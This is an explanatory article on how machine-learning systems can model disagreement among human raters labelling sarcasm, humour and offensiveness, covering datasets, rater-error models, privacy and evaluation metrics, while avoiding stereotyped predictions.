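# Modelling human disagreement in subjective labels while avoiding stereotyped model outputs

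## Why people label the same joke differently, and what a model can learn from it

Many language-processing systems learn from labels that people give to text, such as whether a reply is sarcastic or a remark is offensive. People often disagree on these labels, and whoever builds the system has to decide how to handle the disagreement. In a made-up example, someone posts "Finished the report at 3 a.m." and a colleague replies "Wow, what dedication." Of five people asked whether the reply is sarcastic, three say yes and two say no.

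Each of the five is a *rater* (often called an "annotator"), and the post with its reply is the *item*. Researchers usually keep only the majority's answer, here "sarcastic", as the item's *hard label*. A *soft label* instead gives the share of raters who chose each answer, here 0.6 for sarcastic and 0.4 for not sarcastic. A *contested item* is one on which the raters disagreed.

Real data look much the same. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting labels of this kind. In one item, a person walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the person answers "hi". Four raters scored the sarcasm of that answer from 1 (none) to 6 (complete), giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is therefore 0.5 for the score 1 and 0.25 each for 2 and 3. These numbers don't show whether the rater who gave the 3 thought the reply was curt without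 an exclamation mark or clicked the wrong button.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text. "Wow, what dedication" can be praise or mockery, depending on a tone of voice that writing leaves out. Medical text can be ambiguous too. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers what relation a medical sentence expressed between two marked terms. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers split over another sentence, which mentioned that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but a quicker reader may miss this because the sentence doesn't state it.

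Context would settle some of these cases. A rater who knew the two colleagues were close friends, or that they could not stand each other, would have less to guess, but labelling projects rarely supply such facts. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that context matters. Raters judge hate speech differently once they learn the author's probable race or dialect, and more than half of the workers surveyed on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wanted more context.

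Vague instructions also cause disagreement. If nobody has told the five raters whether friendly teasing counts as sarcasm, some will count it and some will not. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, notes that fine-grained ratings produce more spread than yes-or-no questions. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement but do not improve the labels, because they force raters to make choices they may not agree with.

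Some disagreement is plain error. Raters misread the question, click the wrong answer or rush through the task for the money. Raters also contradict themselves; according to Xu and Jurgens's summary, *Consistency is Key* (2023) found inconsistent answers around a quarter of the time across four tasks.

The remaining disagreement reflects real differences between people in taste, experience or values. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a study of tweets from vulnerable populations in Chicago. Community members marked more of the posts as aggressive than student raters did, out of protectiveness toward their own neighbourhoods. The link between such differences and demographics is easy to overstate. For hate speech, Fleisig and colleagues report that race helps predict who will disagree but gender and education do not, and that people's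 social media habits and their opinion of online toxicity help a great deal.

Error probably accounts for the smaller part of the disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two collections of human preferences, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The raters were making general judgements about which AI-written reply was better, so the proportion could differ for jokes. But the one comparable attempt on offensive language had a similar result. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted tweets by the reason for the disagreement and found that subjectivity outweighed sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information.

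A formula from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes the distinction exact. Write μ_i for the common reading of item i and δ_ir for the distance between that reading and rater r's own. The rater's honest view is then

μ_ir = μ_i + δ_ir

and the label the rater actually records departs from this view by a further amount, the measurement error. Taste, experience and values belong in δ; slips and inattention belong in the error. One label per rater gives only the total, so separating the two takes something more, such as a second label from the same person on a later day.

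Raters can also disagree without showing it in their labels. Munir and colleagues describe paid raters who give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own view, because a deviating label can cost them their pay. Their agreement is then poor evidence that people see an item the same way.

Sarcasm and humour draw on nearly all of these sources at once. A sarcastic remark usually means the opposite of its words, so the ambiguity is deliberate, and the rater has to work out the speaker's intention from shared knowledge. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) gives the example of a remark that something is "80% halal", which is ironic only to a reader who knows that food is either halal or not. Another of its examples is a joke in which Donald Trump changes a lightbulb because he heard that Obama had installed it. Understanding the joke takes some knowledge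 of American politics, and Republicans are less likely to laugh at it. Culture also affects the labels. *iSarcasm* (2019) describes a study in which Indian and American raters disagreed about sarcasm more across the two nationalities than within them.

The effect on agreement is large. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For posts from online debates, *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports an alpha of .68 on whether one post disagrees with another, but only .23 on whether it is sarcastic. Agreement on jokes is also low. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026) and agreed on about a third.

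### From noise to information

The older way of handling all this treats departures from the common answer as mistakes. Its classic form comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, where observers make errors and nobody has the patient's true answer to check them against. Their model gives each item i one hidden true label z, and each rater r a set of error rates a_r: how often that rater answers "not sarcastic" when the truth is "sarcastic", and the reverse. The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and computes every rater's error rates against the guess. It then recomputes the probable true labels with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In symbols, it looks for the error rates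 that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_z p(z) Π_r p(y_ir | z, a_r)

where y_ir is the label that rater r gave item i, and p(z) is how common each true label is.

Assuming that every reply has one true label can make a model nearly certain about a contested item. Suppose that half of all replies are sarcastic and that every rater is right 80% of the time. If five people vote three to two that the reply about the report is sarcastic, the probability that it "truly" is sarcastic is 0.8. If fifty people split thirty to twenty, the same proportions, the odds become about a million to one. Even if raters are right only 60% of the time, the probability is 98%. This near-certainty is justified if the reply has a true label that twenty people got wrong. But if those twenty simply hear sincere praise, it comes entirely from the assumption that one answer had to be true. Munir and colleagues argue more generally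 that statistical models of rater error mistake cultural differences for random noise.

Aroyo and Welty set out to refute seven "myths" of labelling. The first two are that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Against the second, they wrote that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They still wanted to catch careless workers, but they marked a worker as low quality only if that worker kept disagreeing with the crowd *and* did not generally agree with any other worker, so a minority who share an interpretation would pass.

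Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current term, "human label variation", and preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two sides cannot both be right. The term covers plausible differences, not errors. A research programme called *perspectivism* formed around the same time. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version, in which researchers collect many labels per item but may still merge them into one, from a strong version, in which they keep all the labels through training and testing. Xu and colleagues go further and want developers to preserve variation for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values. One can adopt strong perspectivism without accepting this ethical claim.

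A single true label can still be right for some questions. Plank accepts one for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?" But people can disagree even on that question. Fleisig and colleagues mention a study in which people differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

### Three things a model can predict

A model that learns from these labels needs a target, and the choice decides how much of the raters' information survives.

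The simplest training target is the majority label. Three of the five raters called the reply about the report sarcastic, so its label is "sarcastic", the same as if all five had agreed. This discards the two dissenting labels, and across a whole dataset it may repeatedly discard the views of the same people. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately often with white raters. The majority label can also represent raters poorly overall. In an emotion recognition study described by Cabitza and colleagues, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

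A model can instead predict the distribution of labels, the 0.6 and the 0.4. This soft label records the size of the minority but not who was in it. Two replies can have the same soft label even though the two people who heard no sarcasm in the first heard it in the second. The soft label also doesn't show why raters disagreed, since the 0.4 is the same whether two raters had a different sense of humour or weren't paying attention. With only five raters, it is also a coarse estimate, because one changed vote moves it by 0.2.

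The most detailed prediction target is the individual rater's label. A *perspectivist model*, as the term is used here, predicts how a particular rater, or a group of like-minded raters, would label an item. Leonardelli and colleagues made this a separate task in their competition, alongside predicting the distribution. Individual predictions can be combined into a distribution, but a distribution alone doesn't show which rater gave which label. To combine them, the builder has to add up the probabilities rather than count each rater's most likely answer. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of answering "sarcastic", counting likely answers gives five votes to none, while adding the probabilities gives the expected split of three to two.

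To predict how an individual rater will label a joke, a model needs a history of that rater's labels, so it has little to go on for someone who has never labelled anything. It can also learn a rater's mistakes along with their taste. Predicting labels for groups eases the data shortage but ignores differences within each group.

A model builder who needs one final decision can still keep the minority labels. Xu and colleagues give the example of courts, which issue a single binding ruling by majority vote but also record the dissenting opinions.

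### How stereotypes get in

Keeping more of the raters' judgements also means keeping more of the flaws in them. A *stereotyped output* follows a general belief about a social group where the evidence about its members does not support it, or demeans the group by invoking such a belief. Loakman and colleagues cite research in which older people had more trouble recognising intended sarcasm. A model that gives a seventy-year-old a somewhat lower probability of recognising sarcasm is therefore following evidence, but one that predicts every seventy-year-old will miss it goes beyond that evidence and is following a stereotype.

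The second half, which concerns insult, is harder to apply. In another of Loakman and colleagues' examples, a man changes a lightbulb by holding it and waiting for the world to revolve around him. Some readers will find this joke demeaning to men and others will find it harmless, so people can also disagree about whether an output is stereotyped.

Stereotyped outputs have three sources, one of which is prejudice in the labels. If a third of raters call a harmless post offensive because of its author's dialect, a model that faithfully reproduces the label distribution will also call it offensive a third of the time. Xu and Jurgens list studies that link raters' political and racial attitudes to their judgements of toxicity, including how they judge African American English. Fleisig and colleagues explain why the word "bias" is confusing here. A rater whose labels are far from the average is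 biased in the statistical sense, but that rater may be the only one who knows the community in question, and the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

A model can also introduce stereotypes. In *demographic prompting*, which developers sometimes use instead of asking real people, a language model is told to judge as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education. Without real labels from the group, the model can only draw on associations it picked up in training. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) warns that such simulation may reduce raters to "stereotype-prone profiles". Even a correct group average is misleading if a model applies it to every member, an error known as the ecological fallacy.

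The remaining route is reward training, in which developers score a model's attempts at jokes and reinforce the ones that score well. If the scorers prefer jokes that mock a group, or merely do not penalise them, training can make such jokes more frequent even if nobody asked for them. For *HumorGen*, a language model judged nearly 42,000 pairs of jokes and tagged the faults of each losing joke. It tagged 69% of the losing jokes as having a weak punchline and 0.5% as offensive. Perhaps few of the jokes were offensive to begin with. But if the judge seldom penalised jokes for being offensive, training on its verdicts would do little to discourage them.

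The builder of such a model therefore has to match the real spread of human judgement while avoiding stereotyped outputs. Sometimes one improvement achieves both. If a model relies on a cliché and wrongly predicts how older women would rate a joke, real ratings from older women can make it more accurate and less stereotyped. The two aims conflict when the labels are prejudiced, because a model that matches them more closely also reproduces more of the prejudice. Pushing the model toward the same prediction for every group could reduce the prejudice, but on the Chicago tweets it would also erase the difference between the community members and the students, who had consistently underestimated the aggression.

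## Collecting labels that keep the disagreement

Many datasets were published with only the majority label for each item, so a model can't learn the spread of human judgements from them. Anyone collecting new labels has to decide what to ask, whom to recruit, how many people should label each item and what to store besides the labels.

### What to ask

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *descriptive* instructions, which ask raters for their own view, from *prescriptive* instructions, which ask them to apply a written standard whatever they think of it. To compare the two, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each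 post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 and 1 mean the same as for Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. Detailed guidelines therefore removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. The control group also disagreed about mostly the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members relied on their own opinions.

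Prescriptive instructions suit a content moderation team applying one policy to everyone. Disagreement then points to a careless rater or a gap in the guidelines, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. Descriptive instructions suit anyone who wants to model how people differ. But low agreement then no longer reveals bad data, since a kappa of 0.20 may come entirely from honest differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against failing to choose between the two, because the labels are then neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

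Even good guidelines leave room for personal judgement. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá labelled 436 texts as sarcastic or not, using guidelines that the team had refined on 20 practice examples. All three agreed on 83% of the texts, but one labelled 31% of the texts sarcastic and another 46%. When the researchers talked to them afterwards, they found that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence before using the label.

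A question about sarcasm also has to make clear whether it concerns what the speaker meant or how a reader takes it. *iSarcasm* compares the labels that authors gave their own tweets with the majority vote of three outside raters. The vote missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. The paper concludes that nobody should trust outside labels for sarcasm. That follows if the model has to detect intentions, but outside raters are the right people to ask if it has to predict how readers will take a reply.

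Questions about jokes need the same care. One person can give different answers to "Is this meant as a joke?", "Do you find this funny?" and "Would most people find this funny?", and only the second question is about that person's own taste.

### Two datasets, and a third for humour

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected both the speaker's and the reader's view of how sarcastic a reply is. Their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus pairs short situations involving an imaginary acquaintance, Steve, with replies that online participants wrote. In one situation, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own any plants. One participant replied that it might do as an outdoor shower. Participants rated the sarcasm of their own replies from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely") only after answering every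 situation, so that the word "sarcasm" would not influence what they wrote.

Outside raters then scored the replies on the same scale. In the first part of the project, 60 speakers each answered 32 situations, and six raters scored each speaker's replies. In the second part, 128 speakers each answered 40 new situations, with four raters per speaker. The two parts produced 7,040 replies and nearly 32,000 ratings from 872 outside raters. The version that Leonardelli and colleagues used for their 2025 competition contains 7,036 of the replies. Speakers rated 31% of the replies as at least somewhat sarcastic, compared with 34% according to the outside labels.

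Raters in this corpus know the whole situation, which people judging a stray tweet usually don't. But the speakers risked nothing by being rude to Steve, an imaginary friend, so their replies may differ from what people say to real friends. Each outside rater also saw the replies of only one speaker, so high scores could mean either that the rater hears sarcasm easily or that the speaker was very sarcastic. Only the scores from the three or five other people who rated the same replies can help distinguish the two.

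MultiPICo, the Multilingual Perspectivist Irony Corpus, contains 18,778 real exchanges from Reddit and Twitter, each made up of a post and a reply, in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Its 506 raters answered yes or no to whether a reply was ironic, given the post. Leonardelli and colleagues count 94,342 labels, about five per item, though some items have as few as 2 and others as many as 21. The average rater labelled about 186 items, compared with 37 in the sarcasm corpus, so MultiPICo offers far more evidence about each person's habits. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how ironic a rater found the reply.

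The dataset covers some languages more than others. Spanish has 4,683 items and 122 raters, while Hindi has 786 items and 24 raters, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face. The dataset also includes details about the raters, including age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and whether they study or have a job.

The first edition of Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, in 2021, used a humour dataset by Simpson and colleagues (2019), in which raters chose the funnier of two short texts. Comparing texts avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 4 may be another's 2. But a comparison can't show whether the rater found either text funny.

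### Whom to ask

Röttger and colleagues advise dataset makers to decide first whose judgements the labels should represent. One project they cite recruited women journalists to label a dataset of harassment against women journalists. If the model should represent the general public, crowdsourcing platforms are convenient but skewed. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the American population. Projects there often don't limit how many items one person may label, so a few people can dominate a dataset. Quotas for groups help with the skew, and a cap on items per rater helps keep a few people from dominating. The sarcasm corpus effectively had a cap, since nobody rated more than 40 replies.

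Translation complicates labelling in multilingual projects. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because the Spanish words for some labels covered a slightly different set of objects than the English ones. Translations of "ironic" could likewise differ in meaning across nine languages.

The number of matching raters falls quickly as the builder adds traits to a demographic profile. MultiPICo's 74 English raters come from the UK, the US, Ireland, Australia and India, which would be about 15 per country if they were spread evenly. Splitting each country's raters by gender and three age bands would leave two or three people per group, and they may not have labelled the same items. Later users can shrink the groups further by excluding raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) samples both datasets but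 excludes raters with a missing age or gender and those whose gender is non-binary or undisclosed.

### How many people per item

Suppose that 40% of the people whom the model should represent would call a certain reply sarcastic. A handful of randomly chosen raters will give only a rough estimate of that share. If the true share is p and n people label the item, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is

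√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.4, the standard error is 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, halving it takes four times as many people. With five raters, the majority will call this reply sarcastic about 32% of the time, although most people would not.

Small panels also make contested items look settled. If 20% of people hear sarcasm in a reply, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that none of five raters will hear it. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on 66% of the items in EPIC, an English irony corpus with just under five raters per item. Some of the remaining 34% would probably have split raters too if more people had labelled them.

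Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. They mention a project that asked 641 people about the toxicity of social media posts but could cover only 15 posts. On most budgets, researchers have to choose between more items and more raters per item, since 5,000 labels can cover 1,000 items five times or 50 items a hundred times.

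For training, it is often reasonable to label more items with fewer raters each. The errors in the soft labels go in both directions, and a model fitted to thousands of items can average much of them out. Test items are different because the builder compares each prediction with a recorded share. Even a model that correctly predicted 0.4 would miss the share among five raters by 0.17 on average. It therefore makes sense to spend more on a smaller test set with many raters per item.

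### Telling mistakes from real differences

Recruiting more people reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the effect of mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* attributes labelling error to the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and passing lapses, such as those caused by tiredness or distraction. Repeating some items for the same rater, as suggested earlier, reveals only the lapses.

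The repeats also allow a rough correction. Assume that on a yes-or-no question, a rater records the opposite of their real view with probability e. Two answers from the same person will then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The self-contradiction rate of about a quarter that Xu and Jurgens cite would make e about 0.15. The recorded share of "sarcastic" answers will on average be

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

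so a reply that only 20% of people hear as sarcastic will show a share of about 29%, however many raters label it. Random slips thus make a fairly clear item look more contested than it is. A builder who knows e can reverse the effect by subtracting e from the recorded share and dividing the result by 1 − 2e. The correction assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions and on every item. It also needs raters who have forgotten their first answer, since those who remember it will look more consistent than they are.

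Asking raters to label the same item twice doesn't catch a lasting misunderstanding. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of a rater who twice marks a true statement about vitamin D as false. Someone who thinks "sarcastic" means "rude" will be just as consistent. Control items, whose answers the researchers consider beyond dispute, can reveal some of these cases, and Fleisig and colleagues regard them as a promising check. But there are few safe controls for sarcasm. Even when Steve said a plain "hi" and got "hi" back, one rater scored the reply as 3.

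Another way to find misunderstandings is to ask raters for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a task in which raters decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accept their own explanation.

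The raters still endorsed 89% of their explanations when they reconsidered them. This test removed 129 of the 878 different labels the items had received in total, or about 15%, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The items kept 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained.

A withdrawn label isn't always clearly a mistake. In one example, raters compared a text saying that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater answered "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. In the second round, this rater read colleagues' explanations that the text gives no maximum price, and rejected the original answer. Two of the other three raters accepted that answer. The rater may have noticed a slip or been persuaded by a better argument, but the procedure counts the label as an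 error either way.

The method also takes a lot of rater time. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to about 20 minutes of work per item. The method would also fit humour less well than logic, since "it made me laugh" is hard to reject as an explanation.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use statistics instead of a second round. Dawid and Skene's model, described earlier, gives each item one true label. NUTMEG gives each item a separate true label for every group of raters, such as women and men. Write T_ig for the true label of item i in group g, and θ_r for the probability that rater r is paying attention. The probability that this rater, a member of group g, chooses label c is then

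θ_r · [T_ig = c] + (1 − θ_r) · ξ_r(c)

The term in square brackets equals 1 if c is the group's true label and 0 otherwise, and ξ_r(c) is how often the rater picks c when not paying attention. The procedure estimates all these quantities together. A rater who keeps disagreeing with their own group gets a low θ and has less influence, but a whole group that disagrees with the others keeps its own label.

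Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew every true label. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four older statistical models got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still got most of them right. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label per item. A builder who relies on the older kind of model may therefore judge reliable raters to be unreliable.

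The labels of small groups remain difficult to recover. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's true labels when the minority made up 30% of the simulated raters, but even fifteen were not enough when it made up 10%. If a project assigns five raters at random from a pool in which one person in ten belongs to the minority, 59% of the items will have no minority rater. Assigning raters by group solves this and costs less than buying more labels for every item.

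Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels and compared the predictions with the unfiltered labels of new raters. For politeness, these predictions matched the new raters' labels more closely than those of classifiers trained on majority labels or on all the raw labels. For offensiveness, the classifiers did not differ significantly, perhaps because the raters' demographics had little to do with how they disagreed.

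### When a filter deletes a minority view

A filter can delete a real minority view if it treats distance from other people's answers as evidence of a mistake. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, give an idea of how often this could happen. They took 100 disputed posts from each of two sexism datasets, and an expert decided that the dissenting label had a defensible reason in 69% of cases from one dataset and 76% from the other. One post compared women to delicate flowers, which some raters will read as a compliment and others as sexist.

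These percentages depend on one expert's judgement. Much of the disagreement in the second dataset also arose because raters could pick only one category of sexism when several fitted a post. Still, removing every dissenting label would have been a mistake in most cases, and it would have removed some kinds of sexism more than others. Pandya and colleagues looked at five categories that raters easily overlook, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice. These accounted for 26% of posts when the researchers kept each post's least popular label, but only 11% when they kept the majority label.

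*VariErr* shows that the number of labels removed depends on who checks them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let raters reject their own labels, which removed 129. Using the other three raters' verdicts instead would have removed 236. Raters rejected 153 explanations for the answer "neither", either their own or one another's, and in 92 of those cases the rater who wrote the explanation still stood by it.

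NUTMEG protects only the groups the builder has named. It assumes that members of a group agree when they are paying attention, so a few older women with a drier sense of humour than other older women would look like careless annotators. Before training their classifiers, Ivey and colleagues also dropped every group that supplied 5% or less of the labels. This avoids unreliable estimates but removes the smallest minorities.

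The safest reasons to exclude a rater are those that don't depend on other raters' answers, such as frequent self-contradiction, failed control items and answers that come faster than a person can read. Builders should be able to undo any filter they use, so they need to keep the original labels, each with an anonymous rater number, the time taken and the item's position in the session. The position matters because, as Xu and Jurgens note, tiredness and item order can shift people's answers.

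### The privacy cost of knowing who the raters are

Methods that compare groups need personal details about the raters. For MultiPICo, the recruitment platform Prolific supplied these with the raters' consent, and the dataset contains no such details about the people who wrote the posts. But leaving out names may not be enough to keep raters anonymous. Among 24 Hindi raters, one combination of age, gender, nationality and employment could fit only one person, and the dataset links that profile to every judgement the person made. Judgements about what is offensive may also reveal a rater's political or religious views.

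Fleisig and colleagues point out that collecting richer data always sacrifices some privacy, and that repeated requests for labels can burden small minorities, especially if the resulting model doesn't benefit them. Collecting fewer details reduces the privacy risk. An age band can often replace an exact age, and developers can drop questions that don't help predict the labels. For hate speech, gender and education didn't help. Ivey and colleagues suggest that NUTMEG could also work with groups based on how people label, which would require no demographic questions, but they have not tested this.

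## Measuring the match to human raters and the presence of stereotypes

A builder can use labelled test items to check how closely a model's predictions match the raters' labels and whether the model relies on stereotypes. No single score is enough for either check. A model can match raters well on average without predicting where they disagree. Its predictions can also move closer to a group's ratings while exaggerating how that group differs from others.

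### Comparing two distributions

Write t_k for the share of raters who chose label k, and p_k for the share the model predicted. The *Manhattan distance* adds up the differences label by label:

Σ_k |p_k − t_k|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the two distributions have no label in common. On a yes-or-no question, it equals twice the error in the predicted share of "yes" (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026, *What Majority Labels Hide*). If 60% of raters call a reply sarcastic and the model predicts 80%, the distance is 0.4.

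The Manhattan distance ignores the order of the labels, which matters on a rating scale. The *Wasserstein distance*, or Earth Mover's Distance, is the probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move. On a scale with K points it equals

Σ_k |P_k − T_k|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where P_k and T_k are the predicted and actual shares of ratings at or below point k.

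The "hi" that Steve got in reply, which four raters scored 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm, shows the difference. Its soft label on the six-point scale is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0). Suppose one model predicts (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) and another predicts (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25). Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5, because both move 0.25 from score 1 to another score. But the first model moves it to score 2, one step away, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.25. The second moves it to score 6, "completely" sarcastic, five steps away, so its Wasserstein distance is 1.25.

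Leonardelli and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm corpus and the Manhattan distance for MultiPICo's yes-or-no irony labels. They note that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, which rules out direct comparisons between datasets. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, solve this by converting the distance W into a similarity score:

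s = 1 − W / (K − 1)

The two predictions for Steve's "hi" would score 0.95 and 0.75. The Wasserstein distance still treats every step on the scale as equally large, although raters may see a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5.

A third common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

Σ_k t_k log(t_k / p_k)

The score is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly if the model gives little probability to a label that many raters chose. With natural logarithms, the two predictions above score 0.17 and 0.35. The second would still score 0.35 if the misplaced quarter of the probability were on 4 instead of 6, because labels that no rater chose don't enter the sum.

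Swapping t and p in the formula gives the *reverse* KL divergence, which penalizes a model much less for ignoring minority labels. For a soft label of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the prediction (1, 0, 0) has an infinite KL divergence but a reverse divergence of only 0.51. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer the ordinary form for this reason. They overstate the problem by calling (1, 0, 0) the best possible prediction under the reverse form, because an exact match brings either divergence down to 0.

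### Why the 2025 competition dropped cross-entropy

Earlier editions of Leonardelli and colleagues' competition scored soft labels by *cross-entropy*, −Σ_k t_k log p_k. The organizers dropped it in 2025 because Rizzi and colleagues had found in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes-or-no labels better.

Cross-entropy, where lower is better, can give a perfect prediction a worse score than a poor prediction for another reply. Three of five raters called the reply about the late-night report sarcastic, so a model that predicts 0.6 is correct, and its cross-entropy is 0.67. If the same model also predicts 0.6 for a reply that all five raters called sarcastic, it gets 0.51. This happens because cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the *entropy* of the raters' own labels, −Σ_k t_k log t_k, which is 0 when they all agree and rises as they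 split. KL divergence leaves out this entropy, so it doesn't have the problem.

Both measures are infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that a rater chose. Software avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny number, but the score then depends on that number. If one of three raters says "sarcastic" and the model gives that answer zero probability, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a cross-entropy of 4.6, while one in a trillion gives 9.2. Bazaid and Zubiaga rejected cross-entropy as a main score because some of their language models predicted how many of three raters would say yes, and so often produced exact zeros.

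Scores based on the majority label don't measure how well a model matches the full distribution of human ratings. If the majority said yes, accuracy treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally good. Expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it matches the majority, can even penalize a model for predicting the raters' split correctly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives the example of raters who split 62%, 25% and 13% over three answers. A model that predicts exactly these shares counts as underconfident.

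### Scoring predictions for individual raters

The score for a perspectivist model compares labels person by person. For yes-or-no questions, Leonardelli and colleagues use the *error rate*, the share of an item's raters whose label the model got wrong. For rating scales they divide each rater's error by the range of the scale and average over the a raters of the item:

(1/a) Σ_r |t_r − p_r| / range

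Here t_r is rater r's actual score and p_r the predicted one. On a scale from 1 to 6 the range is 5.

Four people rated Steve's "hi" 1, 3, 1 and 2. A model that predicts 3, 1, 1 and 2 for them gets the distribution exactly right but swaps the first two raters' scores, so its error per rater is 0.20. A model that predicts a 1 for everyone has an error of only 0.15, even though it predicts no disagreement. Error per rater therefore needs to be reported alongside a distribution measure and compared with a baseline that gives everyone the most frequent label.

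### How an average can mislead

Suppose three raters label ten replies. On six replies, two of the three raters say "sarcastic", and on the other four, all three do. A model that predicts "sarcastic" with certainty every time has a Manhattan distance of 0.67 on each contested reply and 0 on each unanimous one, for an average of 0.40. Predicting 0.8 every time gives 0.27 on each contested reply and 0.40 on each unanimous one, for a lower (better) average of 0.32. But 0.8 is the overall share of "sarcastic" labels, so the model could predict it without reading any replies, and the prediction doesn't distinguish contested replies from unanimous ones.

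Reporting contested and unanimous replies separately shows that the lower average came from better scores on the contested replies and worse scores on the unanimous ones. The separate scores don't show whether the model can tell the two kinds apart, so the builder also needs to test whether it is less certain about contested replies.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compute ŝ(1 − ŝ) for each item, where ŝ is the predicted share of "yes" answers. This value is highest when ŝ is 0.5. They then calculate the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen contested item gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unanimous one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table applies these scores to the ten replies.

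| Predicted share of "sarcastic" | Distance, contested | Distance, unanimous | Average distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every reply | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for every reply | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 for every reply | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
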